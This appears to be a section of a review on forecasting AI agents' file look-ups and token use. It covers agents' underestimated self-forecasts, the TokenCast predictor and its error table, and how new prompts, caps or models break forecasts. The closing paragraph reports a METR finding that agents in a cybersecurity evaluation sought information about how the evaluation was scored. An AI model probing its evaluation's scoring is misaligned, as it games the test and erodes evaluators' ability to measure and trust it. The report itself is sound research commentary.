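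Models also differed in how many files they viewed, even on repairs that all of them completed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 viewed relatively few. Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2 viewed more, and about half of their file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file. For these three models, a forecaster could often correctly predict that the agent would return to a file it had already opened, but would still have to guess which one.

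### Forecasting token use

More research has gone into forecasting how many tokens an agent will use than into forecasting what it will read. Token use depends on when the agent reads something as well as what it reads, because a model's provider normally counts the whole conversation again as input each time the model is called. If the code reviewer opens its 4,000-token test log and then makes ten more model calls, the log adds 40,000 tokens to the total. If it opens the log just before its last call, the log adds only 4,000. Two runs with the same look-ups in a different order can therefore use very different numbers of tokens, and the order can't be inferred from the total.

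Token use also varies between runs of the same model on the same task. Bai, Huang and colleagues ran each model four times on each repair and found that the run using the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run using the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. A forecast based only on the task and the model cannot predict that variation. Experts' ratings of how long a repair would take a person correlated only modestly with token use (rank correlation 0.32).

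The researchers also asked the agents to forecast their own use, and let them inspect the code and run preliminary commands first. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and all eight models underestimated their use. For GPT-5.2, forecasting took less than 6% as many tokens as the task itself, but for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 it took more than twice as many.

In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) instead train a statistical model on records of past runs. Before a run, its most informative input is the length of the request. During the run, it also uses the size of the latest model call, the number of items left in the agent's plan, and the number of calls without progress. The table gives average errors on SWE-bench Verified, in thousands of tokens. The simplest baseline always predicts the median of past runs by the same model. The last two columns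 are for forecasts of the remaining tokens, made after each call.

| Agent's model | Median, before the run | Agent's own estimate, before the run | TokenCast, before the run | Median, during the run | TokenCast, during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 139 | 151 | 133 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193 | 164 | 158 | 151 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232 | 195 | 213 | 177 | 106 |
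| Qwen3.8-27B | 284 | 221 | 192 | 198 | 124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 | 265 | 272 | 218 | 152 |

Before the run, TokenCast's errors were 8% to 32% smaller than the median's, and the agent's own estimate was more accurate than TokenCast's for three of the five models. During the run, TokenCast's errors were 30% to 54% smaller than the median's, so the agent's activity so far is much more informative than the task description.

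The uncertainty is still large. On 48 tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly, TokenCast gave a range before each run that was meant to contain the actual token total 90% of the time. These ranges averaged about 750,000 tokens wide and contained the total 82% of the time. The ranges it gave after each call for the remaining tokens averaged about 380,000 tokens wide and contained the actual number 91% of the time.

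Token use is easier to forecast for some kinds of work than for others. For GPT-5.4, forecasts made before a run were off by an average of 4% of mean token use on questions about long documents and 16% on exam questions. In the long-document questions, the text probably supplies most of the tokens, so the forecast depends less on what the agent does.

### A new prompt, cap or model

A forecast fitted to past runs can fail after a small change in the prompt. When Sun and colleagues told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, Qwen3-14B's calls fell from 2,211 to 1,020 and Qwen3-4B's from 2,118 to 484. Asking Llama-3.3-70B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting cut its calls from 4,377 to zero, because it wrote that it would call tools but never produced a valid call. Any calls forecast from its earlier records would therefore have been wrong. The classifier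 that predicts whether a model needs a tool still worked on Llama, because its labels come from runs without tools and so don't depend on how the model uses them.

A new cap causes a similar problem with agents that keep searching until they run out of actions, as several did with the broken search tool. TokenCast's test of spending limits doesn't show whether its forecasts stay accurate under a new cap, because Ouyang and colleagues replayed finished runs and calculated where a limit would have stopped them. The agents had no chance to change their behaviour in response to the limit.

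Forecasts may also be less accurate when the model changes, even within one family. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems and Qwen3-4B on 18%. Ouyang and colleagues left one model out of TokenCast's training, then used TokenCast to forecast the number of tokens in that model's next call. Its errors were 2% larger than those from using the median of the model's own past calls as the forecast. With records of 20 tasks by the new model, TokenCast's errors were 5% smaller than the median's.

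TokenCast's forecasts worsened more when the type of task was new. With no examples of the new type, its errors in predicting the remaining token use were 47% larger than those of the agent's own estimates, but with 20 examples they were 15% smaller. A developer who gives the agent a new type of task may therefore need only a few dozen new runs to restore accurate forecasts of token use, but would first have to notice that the forecasts had become inaccurate.

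### Agents in real use

All of these forecasts concern benchmark tasks or games. Ouyang and colleagues cite a study of real coding sessions that found long inputs, short outputs and heavy reuse of earlier text, but they note that the study describes token use after the fact rather than forecasting it. Deployment could make forecasting easier, because an agent that reviews changes to the same program every day builds up many records of similar work. Deployment could also make forecasting harder, because users interrupt, requests change, and developers revise prompts and replace models.

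Records can also mislead if the agent's objective differs from the one the analyst wrote down, since look-ups follow the agent's own objective. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had sought information about how the evaluation was scored. If that information had been unavailable in all the earlier runs, a forecast fitted to records of those runs would have been based on no examples of such a search.
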